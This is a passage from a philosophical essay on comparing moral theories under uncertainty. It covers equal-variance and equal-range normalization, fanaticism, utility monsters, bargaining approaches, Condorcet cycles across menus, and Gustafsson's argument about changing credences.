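Jennifer Carr argued in 2020 that one can avoid comparing theories by not assigning credence to them. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains, her agent instead assigns credence to hypotheses about an option's true value, whatever the correct theory may be. All these hypotheses concern a single quantity, so the agent can calculate an expected value without converting anything.

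Aboodi doubts that leaving out theories solves the problem. Suppose Extani cannot decide whether to follow W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, or the utilitarian Peter Singer. He then learns that each wrote down a function to maximize. He can now assign credence to two functions instead of two theories, but he still has no reason to think they use the same unit. Inti does have a reason, because she built both of her hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions and kept one unit in mind throughout. Her comparison would work equally well if she called the hypotheses theories. This suggests that the source of the doubt matters more than whether one calls the options theories. People who are unsure because experts disagree will usually be in Extani's position.

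In his thesis, MacAskill compared choiceworthiness to electric charge. The unit of charge is arbitrary, but each object has a definite charge whatever anyone believes. If choiceworthiness is like this, facts about it would make comparisons correct or incorrect, and a statistical rule could get them wrong. We would still need a way to discover those facts.

Constructivists deny that these facts exist independently of the uncertain person. They hold that a comparison is correct if it would result from ideal deliberation, guided by good norms for forming beliefs, about what to do given the uncertainty. The philosopher Jacob Ross had earlier suggested inferring comparisons from judgments about particular choices. If Inti is confident that she should stop eating fish once q reaches 2/7, then eating loses 2.5 times as much if animals matter equally as it gains if they don't. Tarsney objects that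 this leaves the rate unexplained. A constructivist can reply that the deliberation explains it. A drawback is that two reasonable people with the same credences in the same theories might arrive at different rates.

Constructivism is less attractive for comparing people's welfare. If Ira is in more pain than Jill, that seems true whatever a third person would conclude after deliberating, so comparisons of their welfare need to be based on facts about Ira and Jill.

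### Similar minds

Suppose Ira's and Jill's brains are functionally identical, so that every state of one has a counterpart in the other that plays the same role. To compare Ira's headache with Jill's toothache, we can find the counterpart of his headache in Jill's brain and ask whether that headache or her toothache would be worse for her. If we can compare one person's experiences with each other, we can compare the experiences of two such people exactly.

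Now suppose that the two brains differ slightly, in that some of the cells that make pain unpleasant are less sensitive in Jill's than in Ira's. The same injury presumably hurts her no more than it hurts him, and probably not much less. We can place her pain between his pain from that injury and his pain from a slightly milder one. There may be no fact about exactly where in that interval it falls.

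The interval can widen with each further difference between the brains. If every small change could multiply the intensity of a pain by anything from 0.95 to 1.10, ten changes would leave an interval from about 0.6 to 2.6, and fifty would leave one from about 0.08 to 117, which is almost too wide to count as a comparison. The interval may widen more slowly than this, since one change may undo another, but very different minds, perhaps including those that run on different hardware, may be comparable only loosely or not at all.

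Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a mathematical version of graded comparison. He ranks combinations of a psychology and a set of physical circumstances, and allows some pairs to remain unranked. In one of his models, people can accurately compare only psychologies close to their own. He joins these local comparisons into a single ranking, which works only if they are consistent. Tarsney needs a similar condition when he links theories through intermediate ones, because two chains of theories might otherwise give different exchange rates between pleasure and knowledge.

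Pivato also argues that people already compare different minds when they plan their own lives. Someone deciding whether to get an education or undergo therapy is choosing among future selves with different personalities and desires. These comparisons are imprecise, but imprecise comparisons can still answer many questions. We don't need an exact measure, for example, to answer Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen proposed using a range of weights instead of a single one. If a unit of Ira's utility is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of Jill's, a policy that raises Ira's utility by 10 and lowers Jill's by 4 is an improvement at every weight in that range. If it lowers Jill's by 7, whether it is an improvement depends on the weight.

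Rossi objects that all arguments from similarity assume that people who are alike in the relevant respects have the same scale, which no observation could establish. He also argues that the assumption does not help explain behaviour, because what a person does depends on the relative strength of their own preferences, not on how those preferences compare with someone else's. He seems right about evidence from behaviour. But anyone who rejects the assumption must accept that two people could be alike in every relevant respect and still suffer differently, with nothing to explain the difference. No observation could establish that everyone has the same range either, and that is a much stronger assumption because it covers even people who are not at all alike.

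### A unit built from preferences alone

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, the economists Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask when several people's utilities can share a unit if all we know about their minds is how they rank the possible states of society. In the simplest case, each person's utility is an amount of money plus a term that depends on other things. Giving everyone t more units of money then raises everyone's utility by t.

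The general version replaces money with any family of changes φₜ to the state of society, where t is the size of the change. A change of size 0 must leave everything as it was, and a change of size t followed by one of size r must have the same result as a change of size t + r. Caradonna and Raines call this a virtual commodity. It is a common unit if, for every person i, every state x, and every feasible t,

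uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t.

A virtual commodity can measure one person's preferences if that person always prefers more of it, and if adding the same amount to two states never reverses the preference between them. Under a mild regularity condition, a given set of utility functions, one for each person, has a common unit exactly when every state allows some small change that would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. There is no common unit if, in some state, no change would please everyone, as when two people have exactly opposite preferences.

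When a common unit does exist, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses only the comparisons it supports, and otherwise meets conditions like Arrow's, must add up the utilities measured in that unit. But the same preferences often allow several units. Suppose Ira and Jill will receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ira values $50 at 0.9 and Jill values it at 0.3. A planner must choose between giving each of them $50 for certain and a gamble in which both get $100 or both get nothing.

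| Change that counts equally for everyone | Resulting method | Chance of $100 that makes the gamble as good as $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from $0 to $100 | Equal range | 60 per cent |
| Moving probability from $0 to $50 | Weighted sum, with three times as much weight for Jill | 45 per cent |
| Raising the probabilities of $50 and $100 in the same proportion | Nash product, with $0 as the disagreement point | 52 per cent |

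If people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, a common unit can support only weighted sums, the Nash product and mixtures of the two. Equal range is one such weighted sum, but the theory gives no reason to prefer it to the other methods. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical judgment.

The choice of unit matters less when people's tastes are similar. If Ira valued $50 at 0.5 and Jill valued it at 0.4, switching from the first unit in the table to the second would give Jill 1.25 times Ira's weight instead of three times. If their tastes were identical, the switch would make no difference.

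Identical tastes also show the limits of the approach. If two people have the same preferences, then in any common unit their utility functions can differ only by a constant. Suppose Jill had Ira's preferences but felt everything ten times as strongly. The theory would still give both of them the same scale, so it faces the same objection as the statistical rules. Caradonna and Raines offer it as a test of whether it is coherent to treat a set of utilities as sharing a unit, not as a measure of what people feel. A reason to think that some particular change matters equally to everyone has to come from elsewhere, as it does for Clara, who is certain about the value of pleasure.

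### When content runs out

In both problems, similar minds or theories are easy to compare and very different ones are not. But Tarsney assumes that if one theory is comparable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is comparable with the third. This would divide theories into separate classes, with comparisons inside each class and none between them. Minds don't divide so neatly, because many small differences can add up to a large one. Simone's case suggests that the same can be true of theories, with rough comparisons that get rougher along a chain.

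Defenders of statistical rules can reply that comparing by content gives no answer where people need one most. Comparing two views that differ only about fish is fairly easy. It is much harder to compare a theory on which only happiness has value with one on which only virtue does, since neither contains an exchange rate between the two. Tarsney concedes that the classes of comparable theories may be few and small. Equal variance gives a rate for any two theories whose variance is finite and above zero.

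The fact that a rule always gives an answer is no evidence that the answer is right. But the reply identifies a real gap, and imprecise comparisons fill only part of it. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents a theory's values with ranges instead of single numbers, as one might give the latitude of Chile as 17 to 56 degrees south. When the ranges have no limits, the usable decision rules generally exclude only options that are worse than some alternative on at least one theory and better on none, so they would leave nearly every real moral conflict unresolved.

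One way to fill the rest of the gap is to compare theories by content within classes and use another method between classes. Tarsney suggests that people might weigh the theories within each class and then follow the class they find most credible. This would ease My Favourite Theory's problem of how to count theories, since many slightly different versions of prioritarianism could count as one class. But it would ignore the stakes whenever two classes conflict.

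MacAskill's thesis instead recommended equal variance wherever there is no other basis for comparison. Applying it separately to theories that are already comparable can give inconsistent exchange rates. Take Inti's two views, whose standard deviations were 3 and 5 in a shared unit, and add an unrelated theory with a standard deviation of 1. Equal variance makes one unit of the unrelated theory worth 3 units on one of Inti's views and 5 on the other, which is inconsistent because the units on her two views are equal. The solution is to normalize Inti's two views together, as one class. If they have equal credence, their average has a standard deviation of about 3.6, which gives a single rate. Averaging their variances instead gives about 4.1. The same problem would arise, with the same solution, when comparing a group of similar people with a very different mind.

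Even between classes, content may rule out some rates. Tarsney describes someone who finds Kant's ethics and utilitarianism equally likely, and who could push one innocent person in front of a trolley to save another and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. According to utilitarianism, the two lives cancel out, so only the damage to the car matters. Although the two theories have little in common, it seems clear that the killing is more wrong according to Kant's ethics than saving the car is right according to utilitarianism. If equal variance produced a rate on which the car outweighed the killing, we would have good reason to reject that rate. A statistical rate is a reasonable default where content sets no such limit, but any comparison that the content supports should take priority.

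## Whether theories are owed an equal say, as persons may be

Equal variance can serve as a default only if there is some reason to prefer it to other rates. Its defenders argue that it gives each party an equal say. How good that reason is depends on whether the parties are people or theories, and on whether the normalization is meant to reflect how the parties really compare, to override a real difference for the sake of fairness, or to supply a scale where none exists. An argument that works for one of these aims may not work for another.

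### Reporting, overriding and supplying

Hausman argues that if welfare is preference satisfaction, everyone's best outcome really is equally good. He is reporting a scale that he thinks already exists, so his argument doesn't depend on fairness. The axioms behind the equal-range theorems are rules for combining rankings when a society has no other information or chooses to ignore what it has, so they suit someone who wants to supply a scale or override one. The voting-power argument for equal variance is best suited to supplying a scale, because it measures each party's gains in the units it is meant to justify.

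MacAskill and colleagues argue that no statistical rule could capture how theories compare. They give examples of people whose beliefs seem reasonable but would be mistaken if such a rule were correct. One of them, Meursault, decides first that art has no value, then that other people's interests give him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is worthless. Intuitively, he sees less at stake with each step, and in the end nothing. But each time he drops a value, a statistical rule rescales the remaining ones to have the same range or variance. When his own happiness is the only thing he still values, the rule therefore makes it enormously important.

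The example works equally well for people. Suppose an illness takes away someone's interests until all they want is a good cup of tea. Equal range gives the tea as much weight as everything they used to want. This is awkward for anyone who treats the rule as a statement of fact, but less awkward for someone who uses it only to be fair.

In another of their examples, a woman believes that her family's welfare counts ten times as much as that of strangers, then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude that her family never had any special value, or that every stranger has the value she used to reserve for her family. Both conclusions lead to the same ranking of options and lotteries. Yet a stranger's death seems ten times as bad on the second conclusion as on the first, and a statistical rule cannot reflect this difference.

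Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, denies that such differences exist. When people say that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights, Lloyd takes them to mean that it is a larger multiple of some benchmark wrong, such as killing a human. This reading, which compares acts only within each theory, handles the claim about animals well. But in the family example every such multiple is the same on both views, so Lloyd has to say that no more is at stake on one than on the other. Anyone who agrees needs a rule that supplies a scale, because there is no existing scale to find.

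### Fairness and bias

Lockhart defended equal range for theories as a principle of fair competition. Elections give every qualified voter's vote the same weight, however strongly each voter feels, and he thought moral theories should compete on similar terms. MacAskill and colleagues, following Sepielli, answer that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so fairness can't show how theories compare. Someone who believes in Kantianism too little might be accused of being unfair to it, but the remedy is a higher credence. If little is at stake in a decision according to some theory, the calculation should reflect that.

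Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think equal say is useful when theories are incomparable, because it can keep a normalization method from favouring some theories over others. They explain this with a test: if someone is very confident in a theory, whichever theory it is, the method should not generally recommend options that are very bad according to that theory.

Their first example uses average and total utilitarianism. One could match the two theories at worlds of any chosen size N, by counting one unit of average wellbeing as N units of total wellbeing. MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from Brian Hedden in which the population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halved. If average happiness starts at h, the total rises by 6 billion × h and the average falls by h/2. Whether to accept the change depends on where one matches the theories:

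| Size of world at which the theories match | Reject the change if credence in average utilitarianism is above |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 99.9999999917 per cent |
| 6 billion people | 67 per cent |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

If total and average utilitarianism are scaled to match in a world of one person, total utilitarianism prevails in almost every decision about population size, even for someone who is nearly certain it is false. Matching them at 10¹⁰⁰ people does the same for average utilitarianism. The two theories rank outcomes alike in worlds of any fixed size, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer one size for the match. A statistical rule sets the size based on the options. If every option left the population at 6 billion, total utilitarianism's values would be 6 billion times average utilitarianism's, and all the statistical rules would match the theories at 6 billion.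 Options that change the population usually increase the spread of the totals, which moves the match to a larger world.

This is a success for equal say only if there is no correct match. MacAskill and colleagues report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that total utilitarianism should prevail in such cases. If more really is at stake on that theory, then the fact that the comparison favours it is no objection to the comparison.

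Lloyd concludes instead that the two theories are incomparable. Lloyd argues that any rate that avoids Hedden's result causes the reverse problem elsewhere, for instance when the population can grow by a billion but average happiness would fall by 0.1 per cent. But matching at 6 billion doesn't cause that problem. If the world starts with 6 billion people, the gain according to total utilitarianism is then more than 160 times the loss according to average utilitarianism, so someone should reject the growth only if their credence in average utilitarianism is above 99.4 per cent. That threshold is high because the change is large by one standard and tiny by the other, and theories can have equal influence over many decisions without having equal stakes in each.

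### Fanatical theories and utility monsters

The other example is the near-absolute ban on lying, which only saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could override. If a saved life has the same value on both theories, then for a utilitarian with 0.0001 per cent credence in the ban, a lie that saves L lives has an expected value of L − 10⁹⁴. Even a lie that saved all of humanity would fall short by a factor of more than 10⁸⁴. The utilitarian could lie to save four people only if their credence in the ban were below 4 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

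One response is to give such theories no credence, but MacAskill and colleagues reject this for absolute bans. Zero credence means that no evidence could change one's mind, yet it is easy to imagine relevant evidence, such as all one's intellectual peers accepting a ban after long reflection. They think that even an infinitesimal credence would be overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held absolutist views, at least on some interpretations.

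Equal variance reduces the stakes without changing the credence. As in Sophie's case, if half of all options involve lying, a lie is two standard deviations worse than not lying, or 0.000002 standard deviations after weighting by credence. If the standard deviation of utilitarianism is 1,000 lives, a lie is permissible as long as it saves more than about 0.002 lives in expectation, so a 1 in 400 chance of saving one person is enough.

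This works because the ban makes the stakes enormous in a large share of decisions. Equal variance is less effective against a theory whose stakes are concentrated in very rare options. Suppose that on some theory one option in 10¹⁶ is terrible and all the others are equally good. The terrible option is then 100 million standard deviations below the rest, so even with a credence of 0.0001 per cent in the theory, choosing that option has an expected loss of 100 standard deviations. Equal say limits a theory's influence across all decisions, but the theory can still dominate a particular one.

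Philosophers also dispute whether fanaticism is a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues point out that small probabilities of huge benefits raise the same problem when only the facts are uncertain, and they expect the best solution there to work for moral uncertainty too. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanatical conclusions has worse consequences than accepting them. For example, anyone who rejects them must give up either the transitivity of "better than" or a weak principle about trade-offs. If Wilkinson is right and the theories' stakes are comparable, giving the theories an equal say interferes with a calculation that was already correct.

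Robert Nozick's utility monster (1974) raises a similar worry about people. The monster gains far more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up, so maximizing total welfare means giving it everything. Suppose there are 100 apples to divide between a human, who gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a monster, which gets 100. Giving the monster all the apples produces 10,000 units. Under equal range, an apple counts the same whoever eats it, so every division has the same normalized total, and a preference for equality would break the tie in favor of an even split. That split is fairer but produces only 5,050 units, which is 4,950 fewer.

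The ban on lying and the monster both dominate because of their high stakes, and equalizing the spread stops both. In the monster's case, the even split loses 4,950 units that a real being would have enjoyed, and its defenders must say that the human's claim to a share justifies the loss. But at most one of the two moral theories is true, and when someone lies to save four people despite the ban, there is a 99.9999 per cent chance that the ban is false and nothing is lost.

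This is not a good reason to dismiss the fanatical theory more readily than the monster. Most precautions against unlikely disasters also turn out to have been unnecessary, and we don't ignore the disasters for that reason. But we do have a better reason to restrain the monster than the theory, which is to protect the people who would otherwise get nothing. Utilitarianism has no interests to protect. The four people do, but the two theories conflict over whether saving them justifies a lie.

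### Existence and weight

A common objection to utilitarianism is that it sacrifices some people to give others a greater benefit. This objection does not carry over to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because rival theories exclude one another. If someone acts against a false theory, nobody bears a loss because that theory was overridden. An argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness also fails to carry over to utilitarianism. People already weigh stakes against probabilities when they are unsure of the facts, but this does not show that we should add up different people's welfare. Adding across people isn't a gamble for anyone, unless we imagine, as Harsanyi did, having an equal chance of being each of them.

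Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty also differs from ordinary gambling. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect their luck to average out. But a theory that is right about one decision is right about every decision of the same type, so a person who follows the wrong theory will keep making the same mistake. The same is true of many factual questions, such as whether fish feel pain, and we still think it sensible to weigh the stakes in those cases.

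The weights differ too. Each person counts once because people have equal moral status, while a theory's weight is a degree of belief. This undermines Lockhart's comparison with elections, since theories have no equal status that would require us to ignore how much is at stake. Equal say can only mean that each theory gets the same influence per unit of credence. (Copying a mind also adds a head, whereas splitting a theory adds no credence, which matters for digital minds.)

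If a theory's weight is our degree of belief in it, we can give a fanatical theory less weight when we find it implausible. MacAskill and colleagues mention a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much as on utilitarianism. They find it implausible, so they can give it little credence. We can't similarly count a utility monster as less than one individual because its needs are so large. Lowering credence is a limited remedy for fanaticism, however, because credence would have to fall as fast as the stakes rise.

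The two problems also differ in whose probabilities to use. Equal variance requires a probability for each option that might come up. A morally uncertain person can use their own, but members of a population may disagree about them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this is a problem for any method of combining preferences. When people disagree about probabilities, social preferences can't be coherent and also respect every unanimous preference. This defence is reasonable, but it means that whoever chooses the probabilities also affects how much each person's preferences count.

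### Claims, consent and evidence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, come close to treating theories as claimants by modelling each one as an agent that owns a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to her credence in it. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. Suppose the theories share a unit, so that each percent of her fortune is worth 5 when spent on the cause a theory favours and 1 when spent on the other. Jane then maximizes expected choiceworthiness by spending everything on deworming, which scores 340. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60 to 40, although this scores 308.

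If two sisters had inherited the money in those proportions, the split would need no further defence, because each would be entitled to her share and taking it without her consent would wrong her. Jane's theories own nothing, so Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on the intuition that, when the uncertainty is moral, a good compromise is more attractive than the best gamble. Many people may share that intuition, but describing the split in terms of property rights only restates it, since nobody holds those rights.

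Kaczmarek and colleagues also let the theories make deals. In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets:

| | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

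Splitting the money between fertility treatment and contraception achieves nothing on either theory, so the two agents agree to buy nets. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to the same choice, since nets have an expected value of 3 and the alternatives 0. Suppose instead that all the reasons are ten times as strong according to anti-natalism. Contraception then has an expected value of 45 and nets 16.5, but the agents still agree on nets, because the Nash solution does not depend on the unit in which each party's values are measured.

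Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as protection against fanaticism. Between people, one could defend the result by saying that they consented to the deal, but theories cannot consent. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe the bargainers as different parts of one agent, and Lloyd quotes their remark that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical". Because theories have no claims and cannot consent, it is hard to justify ignoring a real tenfold difference in stakes between them. Lloyd, whose own method faces the same objection, answers that there are no such differences between theories.

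Evidence can also change how much a theory counts. In one of Lloyd's examples, someone with equal credence in two theories can choose a compromise worth 900 on both. They could instead pay an oracle to reveal which theory is true and then choose an option worth 1,000 on that theory. If the fee is measured in the same units, the oracle is worth up to 100. Two people who want different things can't settle their conflict this way, because no discovery would show that one of them doesn't count. A permanent minority that never gets its way therefore has a complaint that theories can't have. Someone who never acts on a theory in which they have 20 per cent credence does it no injustice, and new arguments may raise that credence.

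The contrast is less sharp when we are unsure who has moral standing. In a review of *Moral Uncertainty* by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Rosenqvist (2024) describes neighbours who wanted to kill some harmless rats, and supposes they were 99.9 per cent certain that rats have no moral standing. Killing a rat would then seem as problematic as an act with a 0.1 per cent risk of killing a creature that does have standing. As with theories, the weight the neighbours should give the rats depends on a credence, which evidence could change. But if the rats do have moral standing, ignoring them wrongs them in a way that no one can wrong a theory.

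## Which options count, and what goes wrong across menus and over time

Giving parties an equal say requires choosing the options over which to measure the spread of each party's values. Narrow rules use only the options on the current menu, so their recommendations can be inconsistent across several decisions. Broad rules avoid this, but only by using information about options that nobody can currently choose.

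### Going round in circles

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical rule can lead to a cycle. Their example has three options and three moral theories:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose only two of the options A, B and C are available at a time. As with the two flats, a narrow rule makes the gap between them the same size for every party, so the option with more credence on its side wins. B is better than A on R and T, so it wins by 0.7 to 0.3. C is better than B on R and S, so it also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But A is better than C on S and T and wins by 0.6 to 0.4, so the pairwise choices form a cycle.

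This is the Condorcet paradox, with credences instead of votes. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C even if every voter has a consistent ranking. The narrow Borda score leads to the same cycle, because with only two options it also compares only the credence behind each option.

Broad normalization over all three options removes the cycle. The three theories have the same range and the same variance over A, B and C, so their numbers can stay as they are. The expected values are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C is better than B, and B is better than A, on every menu.

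Someone who follows a narrow rule could lose money in a cycle. Starting with A, they would pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. They would then have A again but be three fees poorer, which is worse on all three theories. MacAskill and colleagues, who tentatively prefer narrow normalization, doubt that such "money pumps" work, citing Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that Ahmed's defence fails if people do even a little reasoning backwards from the last choice to the first.

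Narrow rules also make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. When the options are A, B and C, equal range, equal variance and Borda all select C. Without B, they select A. In an election, this sensitivity gives voters a reason to lie about their rankings. Suppose the rankings in the table belong to three groups of voters, and the Borda score picks the winner. The T voters like C least, but if they pretend to rank A first and B second, A wins instead. Moral theories aren't agents that can misreport their rankings, so this objection to narrow rules applies only to people.

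### Two ways to break with Arrow

In Peitler and Schlag's terms, narrow rules violate menu independence, because the ranking of A and C reverses when B is added to the menu. Broad rules rank A and C the same way on every menu, but they violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the ranking can depend on options that are not on any menu.

Suppose a fourth possible option, D, has value 20 on R and 1 on both S and T. R's range grows from 2 to 20, so broad equal range divides R's values by a number ten times as large as before. A now scores 0.45, B 0.32 and C 0.19. This reverses the previous ranking, even if D never becomes available.

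This may be the right result. If so much more could be at stake on R, the differences between A, B and C on that theory look small, just as the loss of one toy looked small next to the death of a child in Pearce's example. But if D is far-fetched, it is strange that thinking of it should change what someone does today. Peitler and Schlag's theorems are compatible with either kind of equal range, so they don't show which kind of dependence is worse.

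### Three more copies of flat C

Dependence on other options is hardest to defend when those options add nothing new. Suppose the two people in the flat-sharing example find three more flats exactly like C. Neither prefers C to B, so the new flats should not affect the decision. The table compares the original five flats with all eight.

| Rule | A and B, five flats | A and B, eight flats | Choice |
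|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00 and 1.30 | 1.00 and 1.30 | B both times |
| Equal variance | 3.07 and 2.96 | 2.93 and 2.95 | Changes from A to B |
| Borda | 2 and 1 | 2 and 4 | Changes from A to B |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 4.17 and 3.75 | 3.48 and 3.71 | Changes from A to B |
| Mean-min | 2.17 and 3.15 | 3.48 and 2.64 | Changes from B to A |

Under the Borda score, each copy of C gives B a point because the second person ranks it below B. A also gains a point from the second person, but loses one because the dog owner prefers every copy of C to A. One copy is enough for a tie. Under equal variance, the change is much smaller, and it takes all three copies to reverse the choice.

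In *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison*, Stuart Armstrong turns this complaint into an axiom for an agent that is unsure of its own utility function and must choose among a finite set of strategies. Under this axiom, cloning indifference, if two strategies have the same value on every utility function the agent might have, removing one of them should change nothing. Equal range satisfies the axiom, but equal variance doesn't.

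Armstrong also proposes axioms about irrelevant observations. Suppose it will either rain or stay dry, with equal probability. On theory X, only what one does in the rain matters, and on theory Y, only what one does in dry weather matters. In each case, the right act is worth 1 and the wrong act is worth 0. A plan specifies an act for each kind of weather, so there are four plans, and over these plans both theories have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose that in dry weather one also learns the result of a coin toss, which doesn't matter on either theory. There are now eight plans, because one could do the right act after heads and the wrong act after tails, or the reverse. Half of the plans are mixed in this way, so Y's standard deviation falls to about 0.18. Equal variance then multiplies Y's scale by about 1.4, only because of the coin toss. Equal range is unaffected, because the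 range stays at 0.5 on both theories.

Armstrong would have liked a stronger axiom, full independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it conflicts with symmetry, the requirement that relabelling the strategies makes no difference. With only two strategies, symmetry makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the strategy favoured by theories with more total credence always wins. These pairwise choices can form a Condorcet cycle, which is one way the conflict can arise.

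A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests giving up symmetry instead. Real strategies have an internal structure, such as different acts for different observations, which arbitrary relabelling ignores. The commenter adds that one shouldn't be able to rig the result by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad on one theory and nearly neutral on another. That objection applies to broad equal range. Broad equal range satisfies the cloning axiom, and its immunity to duplicates is a real advantage, but this doesn't help in Sophie's case, where a few remote extremes determine whether she may lie.

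### Giving each option a size

MacAskill and colleagues accept that equal variance and Borda need protection against arbitrary ways of dividing up options. They use a version of the trolley problem that they credit to Graham Oddie. Sophie can do nothing while a train kills five people, flip a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has credence in three theories:

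| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Utilitarianism | Switch, push, nothing |
| 30 per cent | Simple Kantianism | Nothing, then switch and push equally |
| 30 per cent | Sophisticated Kantianism | Nothing, switch, push |

Under the Borda rule, flipping the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. But if the agent can flip the switch either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing rises to 0.6 while each way of flipping it stays at 0.5. The rule then favors doing nothing, which lets five people die, only because flipping the switch now counts as two options.

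Their solution is a probability measure over options, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. Someone who divides an option into two must also divide its size. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it, and equal variance weights each option by its size. If each of Sophie's three original options has a size of 1/3, the two ways of switching might get 1/6 each. Switching then scores about 0.17 and doing nothing about 0.13, however many ways she can flip the switch.

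The measure also helps when there are infinitely many options. If infinitely many rank below some option, counting them gives no usable score, but if the measure gives them sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they add up to 1/2. With a measure, equal variance can also handle many theories that have no best or worst option, which broad equal range cannot handle. Narrow rules need no measure for this purpose, since any finite menu has a best and a worst option.

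It is much less clear where the sizes come from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject using a person's current credences about which options will arise, because these change with experience and would keep changing the exchange rate between theories. They instead use the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign before receiving any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on what they believed in the past. Citing Pivato's 2022 review of *Moral Uncertainty*, he adds that the measure is unmotivated, unjustified and added ad hoc to make the theory work.

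Gustafsson also argues that the measure solves only half of the problem of duplicates. Dividing one option into two more specific versions leaves the total size unchanged. But if there is a distinct second option of equal value, the two together have a higher prior probability than the first alone. In the flat-sharing example, one flat listed four times should count once, but there is more reason to count four separate flats four times, and the extra three then change the choice as before.

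The charge that the measure is ad hoc seems partly right. The measure has some independent motivation, since the same device deals with split options, infinite menus and many unbounded theories. But the idea of equal say doesn't determine which measure to use, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. In the flat-sharing example, suppose flats like C together get some share of the measure and the other four flats split the rest equally. Equal variance favours A if C's share is below about 45 per cent, and B if it is above.

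The dependence can be larger for unbounded theories. Suppose that on some theory the possible options have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If the prior gives each option half the weight of the one before, the standard deviation is about 1.4. If it gives each option nine tenths the weight of the one before, the standard deviation is about 9.5. One unit of value on this theory would therefore count for nearly seven times as much under the first prior as under the second, although neither prior looks unreasonable.

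MacAskill and colleagues favor narrow normalization on the practical ground that nobody knows where a given option ranks among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are trying to say which choices are correct, not to provide a usable procedure. That aim is legitimate, but if reasonable priors can differ so much, the difficulty may not be just a lack of information.

### When credences change

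Gustafsson's main argument needs neither a cycle nor anyone to collect fees. Someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. They know that a newly published argument will soon raise their credence in one of the theories to 0.6, and they think it equally likely to support either. They will then choose between going up and going down, with values that depend on which theory the argument supports:

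| | Up, on T1 | Up, on T2 | Down, on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument supports T1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The argument supports T2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Either way, going up is better on the theory with 60 per cent credence and worse on the other. With only two options, narrow equal range, narrow equal variance, narrow Borda, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option all select the option that is better on the theory with the larger credence. Anyone using one of these methods will therefore go up, whatever the argument turns out to be.

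Suppose T1 is true. The argument is then 60 per cent likely to support T1, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The same calculation applies if T2 is true, so always going up is worse in expectation on every theory in which the person has any credence. More generally, if the argument raises the credence from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, always going up has an expected value of 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is less than 1/4.

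This calculation requires no comparison between theories, because each expectation assumes that one theory is true and uses only that theory's numbers. The argument is therefore especially awkward for people who adopted these methods because they thought theories were incomparable.

Gustafsson gives a second case in which a separate random event determines the menu, because one might object that the available options shouldn't depend on which theory the new argument supports. On one menu, going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, and on the other these values are reversed. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. The same methods recommend going up only when the theory that gained credence is the one on which up is worth 7. With the same change in credence as before, following these methods has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

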